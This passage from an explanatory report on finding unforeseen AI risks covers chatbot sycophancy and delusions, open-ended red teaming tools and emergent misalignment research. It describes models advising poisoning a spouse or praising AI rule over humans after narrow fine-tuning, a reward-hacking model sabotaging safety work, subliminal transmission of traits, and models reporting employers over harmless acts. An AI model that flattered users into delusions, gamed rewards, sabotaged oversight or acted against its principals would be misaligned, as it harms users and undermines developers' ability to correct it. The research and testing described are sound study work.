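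Reporting bias could also explain part of the result, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Deepfakes make good news stories, while databases tend to miss slow harms such as psychological addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking, which fall mainly on users. Li and colleagues released their paper in May 2025, just as the press began to report another harm to users that had been building up in private. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added the paper's categories to its repository seven months later.

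### A weekly scan

A small team can review these channels weekly. The procedure below uses the reassured parent as its example because no single report would reveal her problem.

1. **Log each report in its own words.** One week the team finds a post by a nurse who says that a feverish toddler came in two days late. It also finds an app review from a father who writes that the pharmacy's assistant has saved him three trips to the surgery. The team copies both word for word and notes when the event happened, when somebody reported it and when the team found it.
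2. **Wait before coding.** If someone files the nurse's post under inaccurate information on the first day, the team will look for wrong answers and ignore the father's review, which contains none. A month's delay is reasonable for anything that does not look urgent.
3. **Group similar reports.** The team sorts by what happened to people, and not by product or company. Five articles about one toddler count as one case.
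4. **Look for a shared mechanism.** The team tries to write one sentence that would explain the whole group, such as "steady reassurance makes parents less likely to ring the doctor". If no sentence fits, the reports probably do not belong together.
5. **Seek a case that would refute it.** The surgery's phone lines may have been jammed that month. If children whose parents had never used the assistant came in just as late, the explanation is in trouble. The team should also look for parents who used it heavily and still rang promptly.

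People tend to skip the last step because by then they already have a convincing explanation. Any group of reports that passes this step becomes a candidate risk. The team should keep the groups that fail and record why it dropped them, since the same reports may make sense later alongside new ones. Comparing reports from different channels can also help the team estimate what all of them missed.

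### Delusions linked to chatbots

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT launched, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* entitled *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. Østergaard had no cases of chatbot-related delusions, but he argued that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person even though the user knows it is not one, and that this contradiction might feed delusions in people already prone to them.

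He made up five examples. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. In another, a user stays up all night with the chatbot and comes away with a plan to save the planet. He offered only a plausible mechanism as evidence, and few people outside psychiatry took notice.

Reports of actual cases accumulated in the spring of 2025. A Reddit user started a thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis" about a partner who believed the chatbot was giving him the answers to the universe. *Rolling Stone* reported on the thread and similar accounts in May, and *The New York Times* published its own investigation in June. Østergaard, who had begun to hear from users and worried relatives, wrote a second editorial that summer, subtitled *From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*.

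On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more inclined to flatter and agree with users (sycophancy). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in standard tests and in trials with users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

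The update lasted only a few days, so it cannot explain the whole problem. *The New York Times* later reported that in May, after the update was withdrawn, a Canadian recruiter named Allan Brooks spent about 300 hours over three weeks in conversation with ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics.

### Half a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 560,000 people.

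OpenAI's figure represents a large number of people who may need help, but it does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. Roughly 0.3% of the world's population has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users resembled everyone else, about 2.4 million of them would have the disorder anyway, over four times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI also did not compare its users with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

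Because the condition is so rare, even a small error rate in detection can greatly distort the estimate. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. The method would also miss anyone who was seriously ill but wrote nothing odd that week. The weekly figures cannot be added together, because many of the same people may appear in each.

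Clinical records cover fewer cases in more detail. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was in touch with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She had also slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so the case does not isolate the chatbot's effect.

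Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found several dozen patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is well under 1% of the patients, but the true share could be higher, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, because a note that a patient used one while unwell does not establish whether the use or the illness came first.

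The published literature also contains less direct evidence than its volume suggests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on what the press had begun to call AI psychosis, and six of them are conceptual. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* has a table of numbered cases, but Case 21 is an expert commentary and Case 22 is a review of other studies, so counting the rows would overestimate the number of patients.

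### Why the harm fits three categories badly

Someone coding the woman's case with the MIT taxonomy could choose overreliance, because she had immersed herself in the chatbot and trusted what it told her. The usual remedies for overreliance are warnings and limits on use. But the term normally means depending on a system for a task or a decision, and she had not handed over any task.

False information is also a defensible choice, since no dead person was speaking to her. A developer who chose it would try to make the chatbot more accurate, which would help in some cases. But a chatbot can reinforce a delusion without making a factual error, for instance by telling a frightened man that his suspicions are understandable and asking him to say more.

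The third option is to treat the harm as a fault in the model's behaviour. This points to sycophancy and the training that produced it, probably the most useful lead for a developer, but it doesn't account for differences between users. Most people who received the same flattery in April 2025 found it funny or irritating.

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that depends on a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use interacting with the chatbot's sycophancy and hallucination. They call the mechanism provisional. If it is right, a coder who has to choose one category for a case will leave out part of the cause, and different coders may put similar cases in different categories.

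The AI Incident Database had a related difficulty. Atherton's roundup puts nine cases in a group for chatbots and companions, but they mainly share a product type. In one, Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced a Florida man's delusions before his suicide. In another, a Chinese chatbot insulted a user who wanted help with code.

### Has an old illness found a new theme?

Psychiatrists have good reason to be sceptical of reports linking chatbots to psychosis. Delusions have long borrowed from the technology of their day. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* cites recent patients who believed that social media platforms were reading their thoughts, but such beliefs don't show that the platforms cause schizophrenia. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* also points out that schizophrenia-spectrum disorders often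 begin in adolescence and early adulthood, when people use generative AI most. Many young people would therefore be heavy chatbot users when they first fell ill, even if chatbots had no effect.

Unlike earlier technologies, a chatbot answers the user. It responds to a delusional belief at any hour and may elaborate on it, whereas a man who thought his radio was sending him messages had to supply the messages himself. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* treats this reciprocal dialogue as the main difference from older technology-themed delusions. It uses "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label and makes no causal claim.

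Separating the roles a chatbot might play resolves part of the disagreement. The review of adolescent mental health lists four: a chatbot can trigger new symptoms, amplify early ones, "co-author" the delusional story, or merely be its object. The sceptics are surely right that in some cases the chatbot is only the object of the delusion. Their argument is much weaker against amplification, because making an existing illness worse is also a harm. The chat logs in the American case and the Danish records both point towards amplification, though neither can prove it. Whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well remains an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to follow heavy users and similar non-users over time and compare how many in each group develop psychosis.

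Part of the question can be studied without patients. The scoping review describes an experiment in which Yeung and colleagues simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts and recorded how different chatbots replied. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and more readily when the user only hinted at them. Because the users were simulated, pre-existing illness cannot explain the differences between the chatbots.

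## Testing models for behaviour nobody predicted

Yeung and colleagues could simulate users with growing delusions because psychiatrists had already described the problem. They also used that description to score the chatbots' replies.

Without a description of the harm, asking more questions doesn't help much. The pharmacy's supplier could ask its assistant ten thousand questions about children's doses, and a scorer checking only the doses would give accurate answers full marks even if none of them mentioned a doctor.

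Automation can greatly increase the number of such tests without widening the range of risks they cover. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write both the test scenarios and the scoring rules. The system starts from a taxonomy of seven risks, such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), divided into 20 subcategories. It produced more than 1,000 scenarios and detected risky behaviour at rates from 14% to 73% across 11 models.

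That is useful for comparing models on those seven risks. But a critic model checks each draft scenario against six criteria, the first of which is whether it tests its target risk. A draft that brought out a different strange behaviour would fail, and the system would revise it until it tested the target risk. Kumarage and colleagues do not claim that their taxonomy is exhaustive.

### Open-ended testing step by step

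Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In open-ended red teaming, testers look for harmful behaviour without deciding in advance what kind.

They first vary the situations as widely as they can. For the pharmacy assistant, they would change who is asking, in what language, how long the conversation has lasted and whether the assistant can alter orders. People and models both tend to repeat themselves at this stage, and Kumarage and colleagues have a remedy that would also work without a taxonomy. They don't show earlier scenarios to the model that writes new ones, because it might produce slight variations on them. Another model compares each draft with the approved scenarios and flags similar wording and similar plots, such as another scene in which a supervisor orders something unethical.

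The testers save every conversation in full, along with the model version and settings. They run each situation many times because a model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. If it misbehaves in 6% of its answers, a single run will miss this 94% of the time, while 50 runs have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.94^50). If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers, 50 runs will almost always miss it, so testers need ways to forecast rare behaviour from small samples.

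Next, someone has to flag odd replies. People can do this well but read slowly, so a judging model often does most of the reading. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, had GPT-5.4 score replies for "evilness" from 0 to 100, and scored 200 of the replies by hand. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.60, and GPT-5.4's scores correlated about as well with those of models from two other companies. They take this as evidence that the judge is reliable, which seems fair for averages over hundreds of replies. But a correlation of 0.60 leaves plenty of disagreement about individual replies, so this evidence is less reassuring for open-ended testing, where there may be only one strange reply to find.

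The testers then group the marked replies by what the assistant did. One group might be 40 conversations in which the assistant stopped suggesting a doctor once a parent had thanked it. That group matters more than the total number of odd replies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models across eight kinds of misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers and users intend. It similarly argues that two models with the same overall rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

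The testers then try to replicate the pattern. Someone who has not read the 40 conversations writes new ones, and the team also tries them on another model if possible.

Controls come last and often change the conclusion. The team could run equally long conversations in which the parent never says thank you. If the assistant stops mentioning doctors in those too, the cause is probably the length of the conversation, not the thanks.

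### Petri and Transluce's investigator agents

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates much of this work. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the output of any tools the tested model tries to use, and keeps the conversation going for many turns. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcripts on a list of qualities such as deception and flattery, so people can read the worst ones first.

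Anthropic first tested 14 models with 111 instructions. In one of the odder results, some models playing an employee tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be responding more to a familiar story pattern than to the amount of harm. A second version of Petri, from January 2026, added situations and made the simulated scenes more realistic, since a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

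Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, trains investigator agents to find prompts that make a model behave in a specified way. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), its researchers reward an investigator for writing prompts that produce the target behaviour. Over several rounds, they also steer it away from prompts it has already found, so that it finds a variety of them. The investigators succeeded on every request in a subset of a standard collection of harmful requests, and 85% of their attempts to elicit hallucinations produced false statements. These rates don't measure how often an ordinary customer would meet the behaviour, because the investigators are trained to find the prompts that work.

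An investigator needs a target, so it is better suited to replicating an oddity than to discovering one. Petri can discover some oddities, but its judge scores only the qualities named in its instructions. If the pharmacy assistant gradually stopped mentioning doctors, the transcript would probably still score well on honesty and on refusing harmful requests. Testers can easily reduce this problem by adding an open question to the judge's instructions, such as "What in this transcript would surprise a pharmacist?" They should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge scored as normal.

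### How emergent misalignment came to light

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to behave badly in one narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. Researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit group in Berkeley, found it by accident while studying whether language models can describe their own tendencies.

The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), their examples showed risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The model then described its decisions as "bold", although the examples never used words like "risk".

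The team also tested insecure computer code. They collected 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them. When they asked the resulting model to rate the security of its code out of 100, it gave 15. They also asked it to rate its own alignment, and it gave 40.

Jan Betley, one of the researchers, wondered whether the low rating meant anything. His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, and it refused. He and his colleagues then tried harmless questions. The model wrote that AI should enslave humans, told a bored user to take dangerous pills, chose leading Nazis as dinner guests and advised a woman who was tired of her husband to poison him.

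A conventional safety test might well have gone no further than the napalm recipe. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) later tried a standard set of harmful requests on a model they had misaligned with bad financial advice, and found no strong sign of a problem. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions and leaves answers to harmful ones largely unchanged.

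### Ruling out a broken model

Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, was sceptical at first. He told Filan (2025), in an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, that heavy fine-tuning on a narrow task can leave a model incoherent at everything else, and some of its random answers would then look malicious by chance. The team therefore compared models it had fine-tuned on different data.

| Training data | Question the comparison answers | Result |
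|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | Does the effect exist? | Misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions and 6% of a larger set |
| Secure code, nearly identical requests | Is any training on code enough? | At most 1% or 2% misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Is the flaw itself enough? | Misalignment mostly disappears |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Has the model merely stopped refusing? | Far fewer malicious answers to harmless questions |
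| Numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | Does the effect require code? | Misalignment appears |

The model also scored only slightly lower on a broad knowledge test, though its score on a coding test fell more. Together with the secure-code control, the knowledge result makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation. The requested-code control is the most informative because it keeps the flaws and changes only the context. It suggests that the habit of deceiving an unsuspecting user spread to other subjects.

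The 20% figure comes from eight questions that, as Filan understood it, the researchers selected because they produced most of the bad behaviour. The 6% figure comes from a larger set that they chose before seeing the results, so it is the fairer estimate of how often the model misbehaves in general. The original GPT-4o showed practically no misalignment in thousands of answers.

The effect also varied between models. It was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and absent from the small GPT-4o mini unless the researchers specifically asked it for code. A team that had used GPT-4o mini to save money could easily have missed the effect. Evans said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that weaker models may not recognise an undisclosed flaw as a way of harming someone. However, other training data does misalign weaker models.

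### Asking researchers to predict the result

Before publishing in February 2025, the Truthful AI team tested whether researchers would have expected its results, because surprising discoveries often seem predictable in hindsight. The team, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), said it gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans.

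Few discoveries of new risks come with a check like this survey. It removes most of the benefit of hindsight, because the respondents did not know which results were real. But Evans calls it "a little survey", and rating a list of results is easier than thinking of the real one unprompted. Even so, the respondents did not expect the real result, and Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted it.

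Scanners can easily copy the method by asking colleagues to rate a list of plausible findings before announcing the real one. This gives them a record of how unexpected it was.

### Later replications

Other teams soon reproduced the effect with different fine-tuning data. Quanta Magazine describes work at Imperial College London in which models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk with the same title as the original paper, Evans (2025) reported that the effect also occurs in models not yet trained on human preferences. This means the fine-tuning can't simply be undoing that training.

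*Nature* published a version of the original study in January 2026. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code in over 80% of cases, and that the researchers also found the effect in an Alibaba model. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*. In a *Nature* commentary, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared the field to animal behaviour research at a time when scientists watched animals only in laboratories and missed important behaviour.

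All of these experiments used deliberately bad data. The more worrying evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained a Claude model in a setting much closer to its normal practice. Some of the coding tasks had loopholes that let the model score well without doing the work. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed bad behaviour unrelated to coding. When researchers had it help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

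Evans gave 80,000 Hours a second example from Anthropic. Developers keep internal models that comply with every request so they can measure what a model could do without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's turned out to have unintended malicious tendencies of their own. The company did not release these models, but it was using them to help develop others.

Rao and colleagues warn against overinterpreting such experiments. They fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad again. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against the next round of bad advice. Then they noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. The original effect survived, but the protection had come from the difference in length. Their study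 covers a single base model, so the result may not hold for others, but OpenAI's earlier finding that further fine-tuning reverses the problem deserves a similar check.

### Competing explanations

OpenAI researchers proposed in June 2025 that a model learns many personas (characters it can play) from its original training text, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. Evans finds this plausible because a generally malicious assistant is easier to learn than one that is malicious when writing Python but kind otherwise, which would be a strange character with few examples in the training text. OpenAI also found that one of its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes referred to adopting a "bad boy persona".

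Li, Dai and colleagues reject this account. They think that the effect is ordinary generalisation and depends on how closely a question resembles the training data. To test this, they used the internal activations of the model before fine-tuning, which are the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. They averaged the activations for all the training prompts to get a central point c. They then took 822 questions from real chatbot users, all of which a model could answer harmfully, and measured how far the activation h of each question lay from the centre:

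distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

After fine-tuning, questions closer to the centre drew more malicious answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it comes from groups of up to 20 questions and from the best layer of each model, although the pattern held across many layers. A separate paper, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), also found that activations from before fine-tuning could help predict alignment scores afterwards.

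Li, Dai and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as predictable, but this need not contradict the survey, because their measure predicts where misbehaviour will be worst once it is known to occur. Secure code also has a central point, and some questions must lie close to it, yet training on secure code does almost no harm. Nobody could therefore have predicted from the questions' distances alone that training on insecure code would produce praise for Nazis.

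They also tested whether misaligned models share one internal direction, a pattern of activations that researchers can add or remove to change behaviour. For one model, the directions from medical and financial training were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it worse. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, small components that move information between words, and found more in common. Three of the five heads most involved in misalignment were in the same location in every fine-tuned model. Both findings could be right, since the same components may carry different signals.

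The most practical result for testers is that format affects how often misalignment appears. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. Teams testing a fine-tuned model should therefore include some harmless questions that resemble its training material in both form and subject, and some that don't.

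### Subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment started from training examples that an expert could recognise as bad. In July 2025, *Subliminal Learning*, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, described a case in which the examples look innocent. The researchers made a "teacher" model favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

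The same thing happened with worse traits. A student could become violent after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even after researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. Hughes (2026) reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that the training data contained no references to violence.

The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same underlying model. Cloud and colleagues offer a partial explanation. When two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate any output of the other makes it more like the other in general. The need for a shared underlying model limits the danger, but developers often train models on text from their own earlier ones.

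Neither a person inspecting the numbers nor a filter for harmful content would have found anything wrong. The researchers could see the effect only by comparing the student's behaviour with that of students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Open-ended testing of a new model should include a similar comparison whenever the model was trained on data from another model.

### What developers commit to

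Few developers promise to do any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It scored each policy from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, including whether the company commits to look for unknown risks before it releases a model. Internal testing makes up 70% of the score for unknown risks and third-party testing the other 30%.

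| Company | Internal testing | Third-party testing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

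A score of 10% means that a policy barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". To score highly, a company would have to commit to a dedicated process, describe the time, resources and access its testers get, and explain why their expertise is adequate. SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had helped to write G42's policy, though this did little for G42's score here.

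These scores are for written commitments, and a company's practice can be better or worse. Anthropic got zero even though it had published work on open-ended red teaming in 2022 and later built Petri. Stelling and colleagues left such research out because publishing an experiment doesn't oblige a company to repeat it. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

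The zeros are still informative, because a company that never promised to do this work can stop without telling anyone. A company can also withdraw a promise it has made. In an early version of its policy, OpenAI committed to a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored had no such commitment.

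The assessment gives companies little reason to improve on unknown risks. This criterion makes up 20% of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so it contributes only 5% overall. Amazon's lead over Anthropic on this criterion was worth half a percentage point overall.

Companies also need to use what their testers find. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each policy had a mechanism for adding red-team findings to the company's risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could happen. NVIDIA scored 10% and the other 11 companies scored zero.

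## Asking experts through structured rounds of scoring

Some risks do not show up in incident records or tests, but people who work close to them suspect they are coming. An ordinary meeting is a poor way to learn what these people know, because it tends to produce the senior members' opinions on subjects everyone already knows about.

### What goes wrong in an ordinary meeting

Suppose the online pharmacy holds a meeting about its AI assistant. The chief pharmacist speaks first and says her main worry is wrong doses. Everyone has a story about doses, so the subject takes up most of the hour. A man from the night support desk has noticed that parents no longer mention ringing a doctor. To bring this up, he would have to change the subject his boss chose and defend an observation nobody else has made. He will probably keep quiet, and the minutes will record that everyone agreed about doses.

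Anonymity helps limit the influence of senior participants, because people who score ideas in private don't know whose idea they are marking down. It does less to stop participants favouring familiar issues. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, report that participants in their scans drift towards well-known issues even when the aim is to find new ones. They recommend firm chairing, and asking participants whether they have heard of each issue so that the organisers can drop the familiar ones.

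Many scans use some version of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous judgements over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. According to Wintle and colleagues, research has found that the method improves forecasts and group judgements compared with traditional meetings. This finding is only partly relevant to horizon scanning, because it is much harder to check whether an issue deserved a place on a list of new risks than to check whether a forecast came true.

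### The annual conservation scan

The best-documented procedure comes from conservation. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth annual scan, which had a panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers.

1. **Submitting issues.** Each participant put forward two to five little-known issues that might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. They drew on their own research and on an estimated 700 contacts, and submitted 96 issues in all.
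2. **Tidying the list.** The organisers removed six issues about current changes in geopolitical funding, which were out of scope, and merged two pairs of duplicates. This left 88.
3. **Scoring in private.** Each participant scored every issue from 1 to 1000 for its novelty and potential impact. People tire as they work down a long list, so the organisers gave them the issues in one of three different orders. They then converted the scores to ranks.
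4. **Making a shortlist.** The organisers looked for issues that more than 55% of the participants had already heard of, and found three. Participants could ask to keep a well-known issue, or one that had ranked too low, if they thought it important enough. They kept one issue this way, and the shortlist came to 35.
5. **Cross-checking.** Each participant investigated four or five issues that somebody else had submitted, so each issue had about three investigators.
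6. **Discussing and rescoring.** At a workshop in September 2025, the panel debated each issue and scored it again, still from 1 to 1000, as soon as its discussion ended. The organisers revealed the 15 issues with the best median ranks only after the last one.

The organisers usually ask people who don't specialise in the subject to do the cross-checking. Wintle and colleagues explain that they should have fewer preconceptions, and that the specialists will share their knowledge in the discussion anyway. The submissions also stay anonymous during the workshop, so participants can criticise an issue without criticising a colleague.

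The final 15 include some issues that a committee following its usual agenda would be unlikely to consider. One is the plastic fibre-optic cable that military drones trail behind them, which may total 2,900 km for every kilometre of the Ukrainian front line and can kill birds and livestock. Another is that appetite-suppressing drugs may reduce demand for beef, and therefore for pasture.

Anyone who copies the procedure for AI should make two changes. The first is to score novelty and impact separately, because under a single combined score an unheard-of nuisance and a fairly well-known disaster could both get 600.

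The second is the rule that an issue counts as too well known once 15 people in a panel of 26 have heard of it. This works when the panel resembles the people it wants to inform. But a panel of security engineers might have dismissed prompt injection, in which hidden text takes control of an AI assistant, as too familiar when hardly any regulators had heard of it. For AI risks, the organisers should ask whether the people who would have to act know about the issue.

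### Combining the scores

The choice of median ranks can change which issues reach the final list. Suppose five panellists score two candidate risks:

| | Panellist 1 | Panellist 2 | Panellist 3 | Panellist 4 | Panellist 5 | Mean score | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 300 | 320 | 310 | 290 | 1000 | 444 | 2 |
| Risk B | 400 | 420 | 410 | 390 | 380 | 400 | 1 |

Four of the five panellists prefer B, but the fifth's score gives A the higher mean. Any score above 780 from her would have put A ahead. A panellist who knows that the organisers will use the mean therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

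To find the median ranks, the organisers rank the risks separately for each panellist and take the middle value of each risk's ranks. A comes second for the first four panellists and first for the fifth, so its median rank is 2. B comes first for four panellists and second for one, so its median rank is 1 and it places above A. Ranks also correct for differences in how people use the scale, since one panellist may score everything between 700 and 900 while another never goes above 300.

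Median ranks hide strong minority opinions. If panellist 4 also gave A the full 1000, B would still win. This is a serious problem when looking for new risks, because at first only one or two people are likely to have seen the evidence.

Organisers should therefore report how much the panel disagreed. Wintle and colleagues suggest Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. For m panellists and n risks, it is

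W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each risk's total rank and the average total. The totals here are 9 and 6, so S is 4.5 and W is 0.36. With only two risks, one dissenter is enough to bring W down from 1 to 0.36, so it is more informative for a long list.

A lone high score is worth investigating when the panellist may know something the others don't. If panellist 5 is a nurse who has seen three feverish toddlers arrive two days late, the other four have scored A without the most important evidence. The organisers can ask her for a written reason, circulate it without her name and have everyone score again. If just two of the others now rank A above B, the median ranks reverse. If nobody changes their mind after reading the evidence, B should stay ahead and the organisers should record her objection.

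Hearing an expert out matters less if their score comes from misreading the scale or from a general belief that all AI is dangerous. Organisers can't tell the reason from the score alone, so they should ask for it before they decide. The conservation scan's rule for keeping a low-ranked issue serves a similar purpose, although it works only if somebody is willing to speak up for the issue.

### The IDEA protocol

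Scores from 1 to 1000 put issues in order, but they don't measure anything in the world. If the pharmacy wants to know how many children are reaching a doctor late, it needs a method for estimating quantities. One is the IDEA protocol, which *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* sets out for conservation researchers. The name stands for its four stages:

- **Investigate:** each expert researches the question and answers it alone.
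- **Discuss:** the group compares the answers, and the experts explain their evidence and clear up differences in how they read the question.
- **Estimate:** each expert gives a second answer in private. Nobody has to agree with the group.
- **Aggregate:** the facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, often as a simple average.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. For example, they might estimate how many of every 1,000 feverish children whose parents consult the assistant will see a doctor more than a day late. One expert might give a range of 20 to 110 and a best guess of 50, with 60% confidence in the range.

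Other experts will state different levels of confidence, so the facilitator rescales all the ranges to a common level, such as 80%:

lower limit = 50 − (50 − 20) × 80/60 = 10

upper limit = 50 + (110 − 50) × 80/60 = 130

This assumes that the range widens in proportion to confidence, which is crude. But without it, a range that one expert is 60% sure of would count the same as one that another is 95% sure of.

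Averaging again lets a single extreme answer skew the result. The discussion reduces this problem, because the expert who gave the answer has had to explain it and has had a chance to revise it. The facilitator can also report the median alongside the average.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a test in which 76 people with varying expertise, randomly divided into eight groups, remotely estimated 14 future physical and biological events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers could then compare the estimates with what happened, and they present the protocol as a way to improve judgements when time and resources are limited. This kind of test needs outcomes that are measurable fairly soon, which many suspected AI risks don't have.

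Cost is the main obstacle. *Who to Trust?* (Methods Blog, 2018) says that conservation projects would rarely have money for face-to-face sessions or a trained facilitator. The IDEA protocol's developers designed it to work remotely as well, so a small team can afford it.

### When a Delphi study is preferable

IDEA depends on discussion, which becomes unmanageable with hundreds of people. A Delphi study run by questionnaire is better for a large panel spread across time zones, or one whose members would not speak openly. An employee of an AI company may describe a problem in an anonymous form but not on a call with competitors and regulators. Delphi also suits questions without a measurable answer, such as who should be responsible for a risk.

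However, written comments are a poor substitute for conversation. If two experts understand "late" differently, a facilitator can clear this up in a minute in a discussion, but in a questionnaire the confusion may last until the next round. The conservation scan is a compromise, with a workshop between rounds of private scoring like those in a Delphi study.

No method has become the standard, even in medicine. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares five protocols for healthcare decisions, including IDEA and a modified Delphi, because no prescriptive guidance was available.

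### What 272 experts concluded about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, found that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The MIT-led team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

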